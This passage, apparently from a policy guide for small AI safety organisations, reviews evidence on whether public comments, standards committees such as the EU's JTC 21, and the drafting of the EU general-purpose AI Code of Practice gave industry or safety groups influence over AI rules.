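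The chair might offer a compromise in which members can publish dissent only after the final standard comes out. That would remove much of the harm to the organisation's reputation, but it would also stop the organisation from objecting to a public draft while the committee could still change it. With these numbers, the organisation should probably accept, as long as the chair puts the offer in writing and sets a date after which members can speak even if the standard is late.

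## Do public comments change government rules?

The five-person organisation had to guess its chance of getting the retesting clause, since standards committees rarely publish enough to calculate it. US government rules are easier to study because agencies generally publish the proposed rule, the comments and the final rule. Researchers can then compare what people asked for with what changed.

Under the notice-and-comment procedure, an agency must consider the comments it receives but doesn't have to follow them. Yackee (2019), in *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States*, describes this as a right to participate without a right to influence the result.

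### Whose comments make a difference

Early studies, including those by Golden (1998) and Nixon, Howard and DeWitt (2002), found little sign that business dominated the public comment process (cited in Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*). Golden and other researchers also argued that agencies make few major changes of any kind once they have published a draft.

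In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006), by contrast, found that only business commenters had an important influence on final rules. They compared almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules, from 1994 to 2001, with the final rules. Business influence grew as businesses supplied a larger share of the comments. Yackee describes a related study of 40 rules in which people read every comment alongside the draft and final texts. In that study, the rules tended to move in the direction the comments favoured, and interest groups' specific requests often appeared in the final version.

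A change that companies ask for may also serve the public, so a bias towards business doesn't prove capture. In *Comments that Count*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a way to test this for one agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They studied 25 of its corporate governance rules and more than 6,600 comment letters. For each important change to a rule, they checked which letters the SEC cited when it explained the change, and whether the change went the way each letter's writer wanted.

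For each letter, Du and colleagues then subtracted the number of changes that went against it from the number that went in its favour. By this measure, listed companies scored higher than academics by about one change for every three letters. The difference remained after accounting for the letters' length and sophistication. Du and colleagues suspect that the SEC gives companies more weight partly because they can afford to challenge a rule in court.

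Over 96% of the companies' letters favoured management, for example by asking for less oversight of executives' decisions. When the SEC cited such a letter in making a pro-management change, the company's shares fell by 0.7% relative to the market over three days. Shares of the other companies that had sent pro-management letters rose by about the same amount. Investors apparently thought managers at the cited companies had gained at their shareholders' expense, which comes closer to showing capture than most studies of comments do. But the letters may not have caused the changes, since the same companies could have met SEC officials in private.

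Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, are more doubtful that comments drive changes at all. They split the proposed versions of 29 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules into 12,243 obligations, such as deadlines and reporting duties. The agency revised 69% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest. The difference could exist because controversial rules change more overall. Within a single rule, the odds of revision were about 1.5 times as high for the heavily addressed obligations, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Obligations with at least one opponent were no more likely to change than those with at least one supporter.

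Most of the revisions changed obligations that no commenter in the data had addressed. Organisations often send their arguments as attachments, and Fan and Yao recovered only a sample of these, so they may have missed some comments. Still, agencies have other reasons to rewrite a draft, including White House review and their own second thoughts.

Wendy Wagner, the legal scholar who introduced the idea of information capture, and her colleagues (2021) reached a more encouraging conclusion. They found that agencies deliberated extensively over their rules and that this influenced the results, though practice varied a lot between agencies. The studies are easier to reconcile if comments matter for some clauses and some commenters but make little difference to most of a rule.

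### Why agencies cite comments they reject

An agency may cite a comment in its explanation of a final rule without changing the rule's binding text, so a citation is weak grounds for an organisation to tell its donors that it had influence. Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) analysed 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and tracked changes to their binding text. About two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to that text, as Tran and colleagues report. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups.

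Agencies respond to public comments because, since the 1970s, judges have been more willing to overturn a rule if the agency didn't respond properly. Levin (2025) explains that courts long treated a poor response as a sign that the rule itself was arbitrary. About a decade ago, the Supreme Court described responding as a procedural duty in its own right.

Suppose an agency proposes mandatory tests for AI models, and a large developer sends 80 pages arguing that the tests would cost too much. Even if the agency disagrees, it has a strong reason to cite the comment repeatedly and answer it in detail, because the developer might sue and the judge will want to see that the agency considered the costs. A two-page letter from a group that has never sued anyone is less of a legal risk, so the agency can answer it in a sentence. The developer would get many more citations even if neither comment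 changed the rule.

*When Will They Listen?*, a Mercatus Center study of economically important rules, fits this explanation. Agencies gave much more detailed replies to comments on a rule's legal basis than to other comments, but rarely changed the policy in response. Holm and Goodwin's *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (2025) describes research finding that organised interests sent enormous comments that seemed designed for "packing the record" before a lawsuit.

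### Mass comment campaigns

Campaigners often ask supporters to send an agency the same letter, and the agency sometimes receives thousands of copies. These letters show that people care, but the research that Holm and Goodwin describe found little new information in them. Tran and colleagues excluded such letters from their study, partly because earlier work had found that they had little measurable influence on final rules.

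The chapter *Policy Influence* checked whether each lobbying coalition got the outcome it wanted in a random sample of rules. It found little evidence that mass campaigns directly raised a coalition's chance of success. Coalitions with more members of Congress on their side were more likely to win. The *Conclusion* of the same work suggests that campaigns mostly work indirectly, by getting legislators' attention. This indirect effect is hard to prove because prominent rules attract both campaigners and politicians.

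Kinnard (2026), in *Why Comment?*, found that the SEC responded more to higher-quality comments, but was no more responsive to committee chairs and majority party members than to other members of Congress. A safety organisation might therefore do better by helping one interested legislator write a detailed letter than by collecting another thousand signatures.

Ordinary people's comments on AI don't seem to have much more influence. In 2024 the Commerce Department asked for views on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It received 326 comments, 74% from individuals and only 5% from non-profits. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared this consultation with others in Australia and Colombia and concluded that officials in all three countries weren't responsive to the comments.

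### The evidence in comments on AI

Companies could influence AI rules by supplying most of the evidence that officials read. Tran and colleagues tested part of this idea by counting the sources that different commenters cited. They searched the official record of US federal notices and chose 40 AI-related dockets that had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. A docket is the public file in which an agency collects comments on a proposed rule or a request for information.

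The dockets contained 13,698 comments. Tran and colleagues removed those shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, along with files they couldn't read as text and near-identical letters. This left 2,664 comments.

To find the citations, the researchers first had four people mark up a small sample and checked that the four agreed. They then marked 101 more documents by hand and used them to test an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which extracted the citations from every comment. The model found 90% of the sentences that contained citations, and 82% of the sentences it extracted were correct. It was about 80% accurate on links and references.

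Tran and colleagues sorted most of the sources by type using simple rules, such as recognising government web addresses. They used a second AI model, Claude Opus 5, to look up the sources that the rules couldn't sort. They kept only its confident answers, and 620 of the 623 they checked were right. The AI tool that assigned commenting organisations to industries was less reliable. It was right for 84% of a test sample, although random mistakes of this kind would usually make the groups look more alike than they are.

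The comments contained about 26,500 citations, more than half of them to websites. Longer comments cite more, so the main comparison is between comments of equal length. The last column below multiplies each ratio by the statistical model's estimate of about four citations for a business comment of typical length.

| Commenter | Citations relative to business | Expected citations at typical length |
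|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |

Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, and civil society organisations did so at more than three times their rate. Trade associations cited legal sources at over three times the rate of businesses. A company can therefore send a fairly informal comment and leave the legal argument to its association, which may be better placed to sue later.

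Over half of the commenters cited their own organisation's work. But 38 of the 779 commenters in this part of the study made 54.8% of all the self-citations. They were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Businesses weren't significantly more likely than other groups to cite themselves.

Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture, in which companies overwhelm officials with studies that nobody else can match. They think the risk lies more with the few organisations, in any sector, that repeatedly cite themselves. An AI safety organisation could easily be one of them. If only three groups test models for some dangerous capability, each will naturally cite its own tests, and an official may mistake a long list of sources for broad agreement.

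A company can also control information without citing much. Comparing comments of equal length doesn't capture attempts to flood an agency by writing more. A developer's most valuable knowledge may also have no public source to cite. If a developer writes that its internal tests found no problem, this adds nothing to the citation count, but officials may still rely on it because they can't check it. A low count can therefore mean that a commenter has little evidence or that nobody else has access to its evidence.

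The study measures the evidence that commenters supplied, not what officials did with it. Tran and colleagues didn't examine why commenters cited their sources. Many of the dockets were only requests for information, and many haven't led to any regulation that comments could have changed.

Companies have other ways to be heard. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) found that the 21 witnesses at six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024 came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Lobbyists can also talk to officials before a rule is proposed, and again when the White House reviews the final draft. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* reported that 65% of the people at meetings with outsiders during these reviews represented regulated industries, while 12% represented public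 interest groups.

In *Influence and the Administrative Process* (2015), Haeder and Yackee studied more than 1,500 rules that went through White House review. A rule was more likely to change if only business groups lobbied, but not if only public interest groups did. An organisation that gets a clause added through its comment can still lose it during this review, so it should also ask for a meeting.

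### Where a comment is worth writing

A small organisation should probably give priority to proposed rules that will bind companies. The agency has published wording that the organisation can try to change, and it must by law respond to significant comments. Neither is normally true of a request for information, but these requests come earlier, when officials may not yet have decided what the problem is. Yackee reports that early commenters on 36 transport rules seemed to shape what the agency proposed and sometimes stopped it from proposing anything. An early comment may therefore achieve more, though its effect will be harder to detect.

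AI safety organisations may have the best chance of changing a rule when few others comment on it. Rossi and Stack (2023), in *Representative Rulemaking*, point out that many US rulemakings receive no comments from citizens or public interest groups. Business seems to have more influence when nobody opposes it, so the only safety comment on an obscure rule could have more effect than the fiftieth on a famous one. Most obligations within a rule also receive no comments.

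It also helps to ask for something precise. In *When Will They Listen?*, agencies made a change on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. They did so more than half the time when a commenter only wanted clearer language, and significantly less often when the request was substantive. Some clarifications matter a great deal. If a draft requires developers to retest a model after a "significant change", the five-person organisation could ask the agency to state that giving the model new tools counts as one. It should attach its evidence, since former EPA officials in a survey that Tran and colleagues cite said they valued data and technical recommendations. It needn't wait for a journal to publish it, because about 42% of the research citations in the AI dockets were to preprints, which hadn't yet been peer reviewed.

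An organisation should put its request and proposed wording near the top of its comment. Lee (2026) reports in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that some agencies now use AI to sort comments by topic or by whether they support a rule. A comment that supports a rule but asks for one clause to be stricter could be misclassified.

Comments can achieve less when Congress is involved. Yackee (2006), in *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, found that interest groups had less influence on rules when Congress was paying attention or had given agencies clear instructions. If a law already fixes the threshold for testing, an organisation that wants a different one has to persuade legislators.

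The political scientist Maraam Dwidar, interviewed for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, found that agencies change rules in response to interest groups' comments, especially comments from coalitions of different kinds of organisation. A small AI safety group could make up for some of what it lacks by writing jointly with a consumer organisation and a university laboratory. An ally with lawyers could also use the comment in a later lawsuit, because it puts the objection on the record.

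Writing a comment takes much less time than sitting on a committee. If a good comment takes five working days, the eight-person organisation could write 22 in the 110 days it would spend on its standards committee. It also doesn't have to promise silence, so it can publish its comment the day it submits it and criticise the final rule as harshly as it likes.

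## Who shaped Europe's AI standards and Code of Practice

US agencies publish the comments they receive and explain their final rules, so researchers can look for signs of influence. Such signs are harder to find in Europe's two main sets of detailed AI rules. A private committee called JTC 21 writes the standards for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and its meetings are confidential. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. The European Commission organised their work, and they published three drafts before the final text. Companies, civil society groups and people from AI safety organisations took part in both processes.

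### From request to vote

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021. In 2023 the Commission asked them for standards on ten aspects of AI, including risk management, transparency and human oversight, and it updated the request in 2025. The European Commission described the process in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It has five main steps:

1. The Commission sends a request, and CEN and CENELEC accept it.
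2. Experts in JTC 21's working groups draft the standard by consensus.
3. The draft goes to a public enquiry. Anyone can comment through a national standards organisation, and the national organisations vote.
4. The experts deal with the comments, and the national organisations hold a formal vote. Under the emergency measures of October 2025, they can skip this vote if the first one was positive.
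5. The Commission checks the standard against the law. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Companies that follow the standard are not presumed to meet the law until after the fifth step. Even then, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation.

The national organisations vote because they are the members of CEN and CENELEC. They must also adopt each European standard at home and withdraw any conflicting national standard. Before a vote, each one works out its position in a "mirror committee" of interested people from its own country. A company can join the mirror committee in every country where it has an office.

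EU law also gives four stakeholder organisations a right to take part, and the EU helps to fund them. They are outside the national system, so they have no vote. The Commission's figures for their average yearly grants cover all their standards work, not just AI.

| Organisation | Represents | Average EU grant per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small and medium-sized firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on quality management and risk management |
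| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work from a distance |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

Few consumers and workers join their national mirror committees, where in theory they could be represented without needing a separate vote. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* found that civil society made up 4% of the French committee and two of the British committee's 89 members.

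An organisation without a vote can still have influence. Small Business Standards, for example, leads the working group that drafts some of the most important standards, and a working group's leader decides when the group has reached consensus. But none of the four organisations specialises in severe risks from advanced AI, so an AI safety organisation usually has to join through a national delegation, as SaferAI did.

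### Counting the members

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own, mainly by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee. It also included people whom others had described as members, and a few it found through conference profiles and similar pages.

It identified 143 people. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, which together made up 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for US corporations. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the list, while most European companies had only one person.

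The European Commission said in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that the full list had more than 200 experts. It accepted that industry was in the majority, but argued that technical standards need industry's knowledge and that civil society was much better represented than in other work on product safety.

The missing people could change the result a lot. If there were exactly 200 members, the 55% would fall to 39% if none of the other 57 worked for a company or a consultancy, and rise to about 68% if they all did. There could easily be a bias in who mentions the committee online, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect one. Consultants, for instance, use LinkedIn to find clients, and civil servants generally don't.

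A year later the Commission gave the Ombudsman a different picture. JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had sent members a questionnaire in March 2025, and the Commission said the results showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on a members-only platform.

The two counts may differ mainly because they classify consultants differently. Only 38% of the people on Corporate Europe Observatory's list were employed directly by companies. If many consultants described themselves as independent in the questionnaire, both counts could be roughly right. But a consultant may work for a large technology company, and members don't have to disclose their clients publicly.

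Headcounts are also a poor measure of who does the work. An officer in one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty of its members follow the drafts and at most five write them. The committee may have dozens of other members on paper. A safety organisation with one very active expert could therefore have more influence than its share of the membership suggests, and so could a company that pays several people to work almost entirely on standards.

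Large companies can also repeat the same argument through several countries. One expert described seeing people from seven countries raise their hands and say very similar things, and added, "In fact, you realise they all have the same line manager." Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. The head of a delegation has to present the position that the national committee agreed, but can influence that position beforehand and defend it with more or less enthusiasm.

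This evidence is mostly anonymous and comes from a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. But JTC 21's chairman, Sebastian Hallensleben, said on the record that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profits, "even when the latter mobilise everything they can".

### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

A company that sells a high-risk AI system in the EU needs a quality management system, a set of procedures for ensuring that the product complies with the law. By the end of 2023, the international standards organisations had already published a standard for similar procedures, ISO/IEC 42001. It covers how an organisation should manage its AI work, for example by setting policies, assigning responsibilities and reviewing the results.

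An expert who worked on both JTC 21 and the international AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that American interests, especially the largest technology companies, had pushed hard for the AI Act to rely on ISO/IEC 42001 as well. This would have suited companies that already followed it. CEN and CENELEC also often adopt international standards, and their agreements with the international bodies prioritise cooperation where those standards meet European needs.

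One problem, Hallensleben explained, is that ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation and its processes, while the Act covers products. A company can have regular meetings, trained staff and a complete set of policies and still sell a system that discriminates.

The other problem was the definition of risk. ISO's management standards generally define risk as the effect of uncertainty, often on an organisation's objectives. The AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that ISO/IEC 42001 was about risk to the organisation, whereas the Act was about risk to health, safety and fundamental rights.

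Suppose a company sells software that wrongly rejects many disabled job applicants. It expects complaints and lawsuits to cost €50,000, while fixing the software would cost €200,000. If risk means risk to the company's objectives, the company could decide the problem isn't worth fixing. Under the Act's definition, it has to consider the harm to the applicants, even if none of them finds out why they didn't get an interview.

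The expert on both committees said that nobody had challenged this definition at the international level until people in JTC 21 saw it in the context of a law. Critics in JTC 21 also found that the international standards contained too few requirements and too many recommendations, which are optional, so following them doesn't show that a company meets a legal duty.

JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the text line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and changing what didn't. The Commission had also assessed ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled it unsuitable. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the working group agreed unanimously on a new draft on 14 October 2025. The draft then went to a public enquiry until 22 January 2026. Ingenieros.es reported that in October 2026 the Commission announced the citation of the final version, EN 18286,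 as a harmonised standard.

The companies that wanted to use ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged did not succeed. Judging by the public evidence, this was mostly due to the Commission and experts inside JTC 21. The Commission isn't allowed to write the technical content, but a harmonised standard is much less useful to companies if the Commission won't cite it. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The Commission's power to refuse a citation gave critics of ISO/IEC 42001 some of the leverage that a watchdog would have under tripartism through its right to sue.

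Civil society participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a positive difference in the working groups. They may well be right, but no public document links any of them to a particular change in the quality management standard. JTC 21's editor for that standard was a Microsoft employee who had also edited ISO/IEC 42001. The working group's final agreement was unanimous, so the companies must have found the new text acceptable, or at least better than more delay.

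The dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies wanted such delays because they preferred to keep the work at the international level. No direct evidence supports this, and writing a new standard by consensus is slow anyway. But companies did gain time, because late standards were one of the Commission's reasons for postponing the Act's rules on high-risk systems. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that EU governments gave final approval to the changes in June 2026.

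A safety organisation should therefore consider the harm delay would cause before it reopens a clause. A long argument was probably worthwhile for a better definition of risk, because every later step depends on it, but wouldn't be for a slightly better list of documents.

When the quality management standard was cited, the other standards the Commission had requested were still to come, including the one on risk management that James Gealy of SaferAI has worked on. In late 2025 JTC 21 was still resolving comments on that draft and expected its first working drafts on bias and data quality in December. CEN and CENELEC had also stopped the committee from registering unrelated new projects until it had dealt with comments on the requested standards.

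### A complaint about secrecy

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and make the committee's minutes and working documents public. It also asked for rules on balanced membership like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

Its main legal argument was that if harmonised standards are part of EU law, the public should be able to see who writes them and how. It based this on the 2024 court ruling that gave two non-profits access to such standards. The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the ruling doesn't cover drafts or minutes. It added that releasing these documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

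The Commission also rejected the rules for expert groups, which require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest and would therefore exclude people who work for AI providers. That is a good reason not to copy the conflict rule, but it doesn't explain why experts' employers, such as Microsoft, couldn't be listed. The Commission said it didn't have this information because the committee's platform shows only which national organisation appointed each expert.

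In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote to the Commission's president that important questions about transparency were still open. In the letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she asked for a meeting about what legal means the Commission had to make the standards bodies more open.

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission properly reviewed the substance of standards before approving them and was working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to push the standards bodies to be more transparent, and suggested several ways to do so.

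The complaint took 16 months and changed no rules, but it made the Commission explain in writing how it supervises JTC 21, including why it rejected ISO/IEC 42001. A group outside JTC 21 obtained this explanation, which is now some of the best evidence about what happened inside the committee.

### Letting the Commission write the rules

Karen Yeung, a law professor, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a consultancy, proposed a bigger change, which would assign standards to one of two tracks. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes their plan.

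The standards bodies would keep the work they do well, such as making products compatible and setting minimum levels of health and safety. The Commission would take charge where people's interests conflict with the provider's, or where the subject is politically controversial. It would lead a more open process and issue "common specifications", which the AI Act already allows in place of harmonised standards.

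Under this plan, engineers could still decide how a system should record its activity, while the Commission would decide questions such as how much bias is acceptable. Sorting the questions would be hard, since a choice about data or accuracy can be both technical and political. Yeung and Shaw recognise this and want more work on the criteria for sorting them.

In its February 2026 reply, the Commission said it wasn't planning common specifications. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate, and might issue guidance in the meantime. If it did write specifications, its officials would need enough technical knowledge to do so, and companies could lobby them too.

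Europe has already tried something fairly close to this plan. For general-purpose models, the Commission itself organised the drafting of the detailed rules and appointed independent experts to write them.

### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

The Code of Practice sets out how providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to show that it complies in some other way. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, describe the Code as a tool to help companies comply while outside bodies develop technical standards. The Code is therefore partly a stopgap, and the same arguments could return when a standards committee takes over.

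The Commission appointed the 13 experts in September 2024 as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals had asked to take part, and the Commission had received 430 written submissions. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published final version of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), the final Code, published on 10 July 2025, drew on input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

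The safety field was unusually well represented among the Code's authors. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who often warns about catastrophic risks from AI, chaired the working group on technical measures to reduce risk. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI was a vice-chair of the group on governance. They served as individuals, but they helped write the text that everyone else commented on, a role that no JTC 21 member from a small organisation could count on.

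Ordinary participants had much less access. They could attend meetings and send written comments on each draft. For the third draft, published on 11 March 2025, the chairs asked for comments by 30 March, so a small organisation had under three weeks to read a long technical document, consult colleagues and suggest changes.

Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs, where the difference in speaking time alone could be large. In a hypothetical two-hour meeting, 300 people sharing the time equally would get 24 seconds each, while 15 companies would get eight minutes each. That is enough time for a company to explain why a test is impractical and answer questions about it. In practice, most people in the larger meeting can't speak at all.

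The chairs had good reason to meet providers, who know how their models work and would have to carry out the measures. But these meetings can also lead to information capture. If a company tells the chairs that a safeguard would take a year to build, people outside the meeting can't challenge the estimate.

Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, which both investigate lobbying, concluded in *Coded for Privileged Access* that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and weakened the rules, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. The Commission denied that the companies had more access than others. The two groups published their report in April 2025, before the Code was finished, so it can't show how much of the companies' lobbying succeeded.

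Governments and legislators put pressure on the Commission too. The US Mission to the EU sent it a letter opposing the Code. Members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act complained in a joint letter that the third draft made assessing some important risks voluntary. Civil society groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, made the same complaint.

The Code was due in early May but came out more than two months late. The chairs didn't publish a fourth draft, so the public couldn't comment on the last changes before they became final.

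### The consultancies' conflict of interest

The Commission also hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, to help with the drafting. In June 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl prepared a complaint to the Ombudsman about the two consultancies.

*Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Wavestone announced in 2023 that it would help French companies use Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, and won a "Microsoft Partner of the Year" award in 2024. It also reports that Intellera belonged to Accenture, which earns a lot of money from generative AI services, and that the Commission's tender had excluded organisations with conflicting interests that could harm their work on the contract.

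These ties would count as conflicts of interest even if neither consultancy ever favoured a client. They don't show that anybody changed the Code, since the 13 experts were responsible for its text. But staff who organise meetings and summarise hundreds of comments can affect which arguments the experts notice. There is no known ruling on the complaint, and the Ombudsman's decision of November 2026 was about standards, so it doesn't settle the matter.

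A member of the European Parliament brought another complaint, about possible discrepancies between the Act and the Code. In the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, Anjinho asked the Commission to be clearer about the guidance meant to help companies apply the law. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) describes a similarly mild outcome, in which she ended an inquiry into the energy that general-purpose models use by encouraging the Commission. Complaints like these take few resources and can produce useful explanations, but a group that needs a clause changed by a certain date can't rely on them.

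### What changed between the drafts

Outsiders can follow particular provisions through the published drafts, which they can't do with most of JTC 21's work. Two provisions matter especially to AI safety organisations: the list of risks companies must assess, and the duty to let outsiders test a model before release. Both apply only to the most capable models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk".

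The first draft, of November 2024, named six systemic risks:

- cyber attacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control over AI
- the use of models to automate AI research
- persuasion and manipulation
- large-scale discrimination

By the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the compulsory list was down to four risks. Discrimination had moved to a second list of risks that companies could consider, and automated AI research was no longer listed separately.

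| Provision | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that every signatory must assess | Cyber attacks, chemical to nuclear risks, harmful manipulation, loss of control | The same four |
| Other risks, such as those to fundamental rights | On a list for possible consideration | Companies must consider them, but decide for themselves which ones are systemic |
| Outside assessment before release | Independent experts assess the systemic risks, including by testing the model, with exceptions | Independent experts test the model, with exceptions |

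Rights groups and the members of Parliament recovered part of what they had lost. The final Code requires companies to follow a structured process for considering risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. A company can still conclude that large-scale discrimination isn't a systemic risk of its model and so avoid the full assessment, but only after going through this process, and the AI Office can ask about its conclusion.

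Automated research also returned in the final text, in a weaker form. It is one of the capabilities companies have to consider when they look for risks, and the description of loss of control mentions models that create or improve other AI systems.

The requirement for outside testing survived the lobbying, which was probably the safety organisations' most valuable result. A company must have qualified independent evaluators test its model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. It is exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company looked for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any.

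The duty is narrower than in the third draft, though. An evaluator who tests a model can report that it helps novices plan a cyber attack, while one who assesses the overall risk can also judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough and whether its reasons for releasing the model make sense. The final Code mostly leaves these judgements to the company.

The second exception could also become a problem if there are few evaluators. If three organisations are qualified to test for some dangerous capability and eight companies plan releases in the same month, some companies will honestly report that nobody was available. Safety organisations can help by training more evaluators, which may do more for outside testing than another round of comments on the Code.

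### What safety organisations won and lost

Safety organisations generally wanted the Code to treat loss of control as a serious risk, to require outside testing before release, and to give the AI Office enough information to check what companies did. They got a version of all three. Companies must write down how they will manage systemic risks and send the AI Office a report on each model they release.

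They didn't get an externally set limit on acceptable risk. Each company defines its own risk levels and explains why it considers a given level acceptable. The AI Office can challenge the explanation, but the Code contains no number or fixed test that a model has to pass. The Ada Lovelace Institute found the same kind of gap in the AI Act, which left others to define "appropriate" accuracy. Companies also don't need the AI Office's approval before they release a model.

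The companies' reactions give some idea of how demanding the Code is. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Several of the signatories already had voluntary policies for testing dangerous capabilities, and signing committed them to more of what they were already doing.

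This may also explain why loss of control stayed on the list and discrimination didn't. The Act's preamble mentions both among the possible systemic risks, but some of the leading developers' own safety policies already covered models that act autonomously or evade oversight, and covered discrimination much less. Rights groups had only the law to support their case, while safety organisations also had the support of several of the authors and could point to some existing company practice.

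If this explanation is right, the fact that loss of control stayed in the Code is weak evidence that safety organisations overcame industry opposition. The outside testing requirement is better evidence, because developers used to choose whether to invite evaluators and now need to qualify for one of the Code's exceptions to avoid them.

### Who gets the credit

Outsiders can't confidently estimate how much any one organisation achieved in either case. JTC 21's drafts, comments and minutes are mostly private, so outsiders know about the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 only because participants talked and the Commission had to answer questions. The Code's drafts are public, but the chairs didn't explain who had persuaded them to make each change, and many participants asked for the same things.

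The best evidence of influence would be an unusual request that only one group made and that later appeared in the text. An organisation can create this evidence by publishing the exact wording it proposes and the date it proposed it. The Code's participants could do this. It is harder in JTC 21 because members are not allowed to share working documents outside the committee. An organisation can still publish its own position before a draft exists.

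In JTC 21, critics of the industry's preferred text seem to have had influence because they could point out that the Commission would refuse to cite it. People from the safety field seem to have influenced the Code by helping to write it. Both positions are much stronger than an ordinary seat, and a small organisation can't get either just by accepting an invitation. It can look for committees where a regulator has to approve the result, and it can put its people forward when a government is choosing who will write a text.

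## What happened when groups left technology policy bodies

A member with an ordinary seat can still threaten to leave. This seems to have worked for Dignum and Floridi in the Commission's expert group, which reduced its section on long-term risks to a footnote after they threatened to withdraw. Four well-documented cases from other technology bodies are less encouraging. Leaving gives a group leverage if the body changes its text or conduct because the group has left or might leave. Leaving can also be useful without leverage, for example by freeing staff for better work.

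### Do Not Track

In 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web, set up a working group on online tracking. Users would be able to switch on a browser setting that sent a short signal, Do Not Track, to every website the browser contacted. One document would define the signal, and another would set out what a website had to do when it received one. The second document was much harder to write, because advertising companies make money by following people from site to site.

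W3C's standards are voluntary. Browser makers could send the signal without anyone's permission, but it would protect people only if websites and advertisers chose to obey it. The group's chairs had a lot of discretion to decide when there was enough agreement to move on.

Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford graduate student, wanted users to have effective control over the collection of their browsing history. The Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), an industry coalition, made a much weaker proposal. It would have limited how companies kept the exact addresses of pages a person visited, but still let them collect and use presumed interests, such as "interested in travel". Perkins Coie's *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track* (2013) reports that the group rejected this proposal on 16 July 2013.

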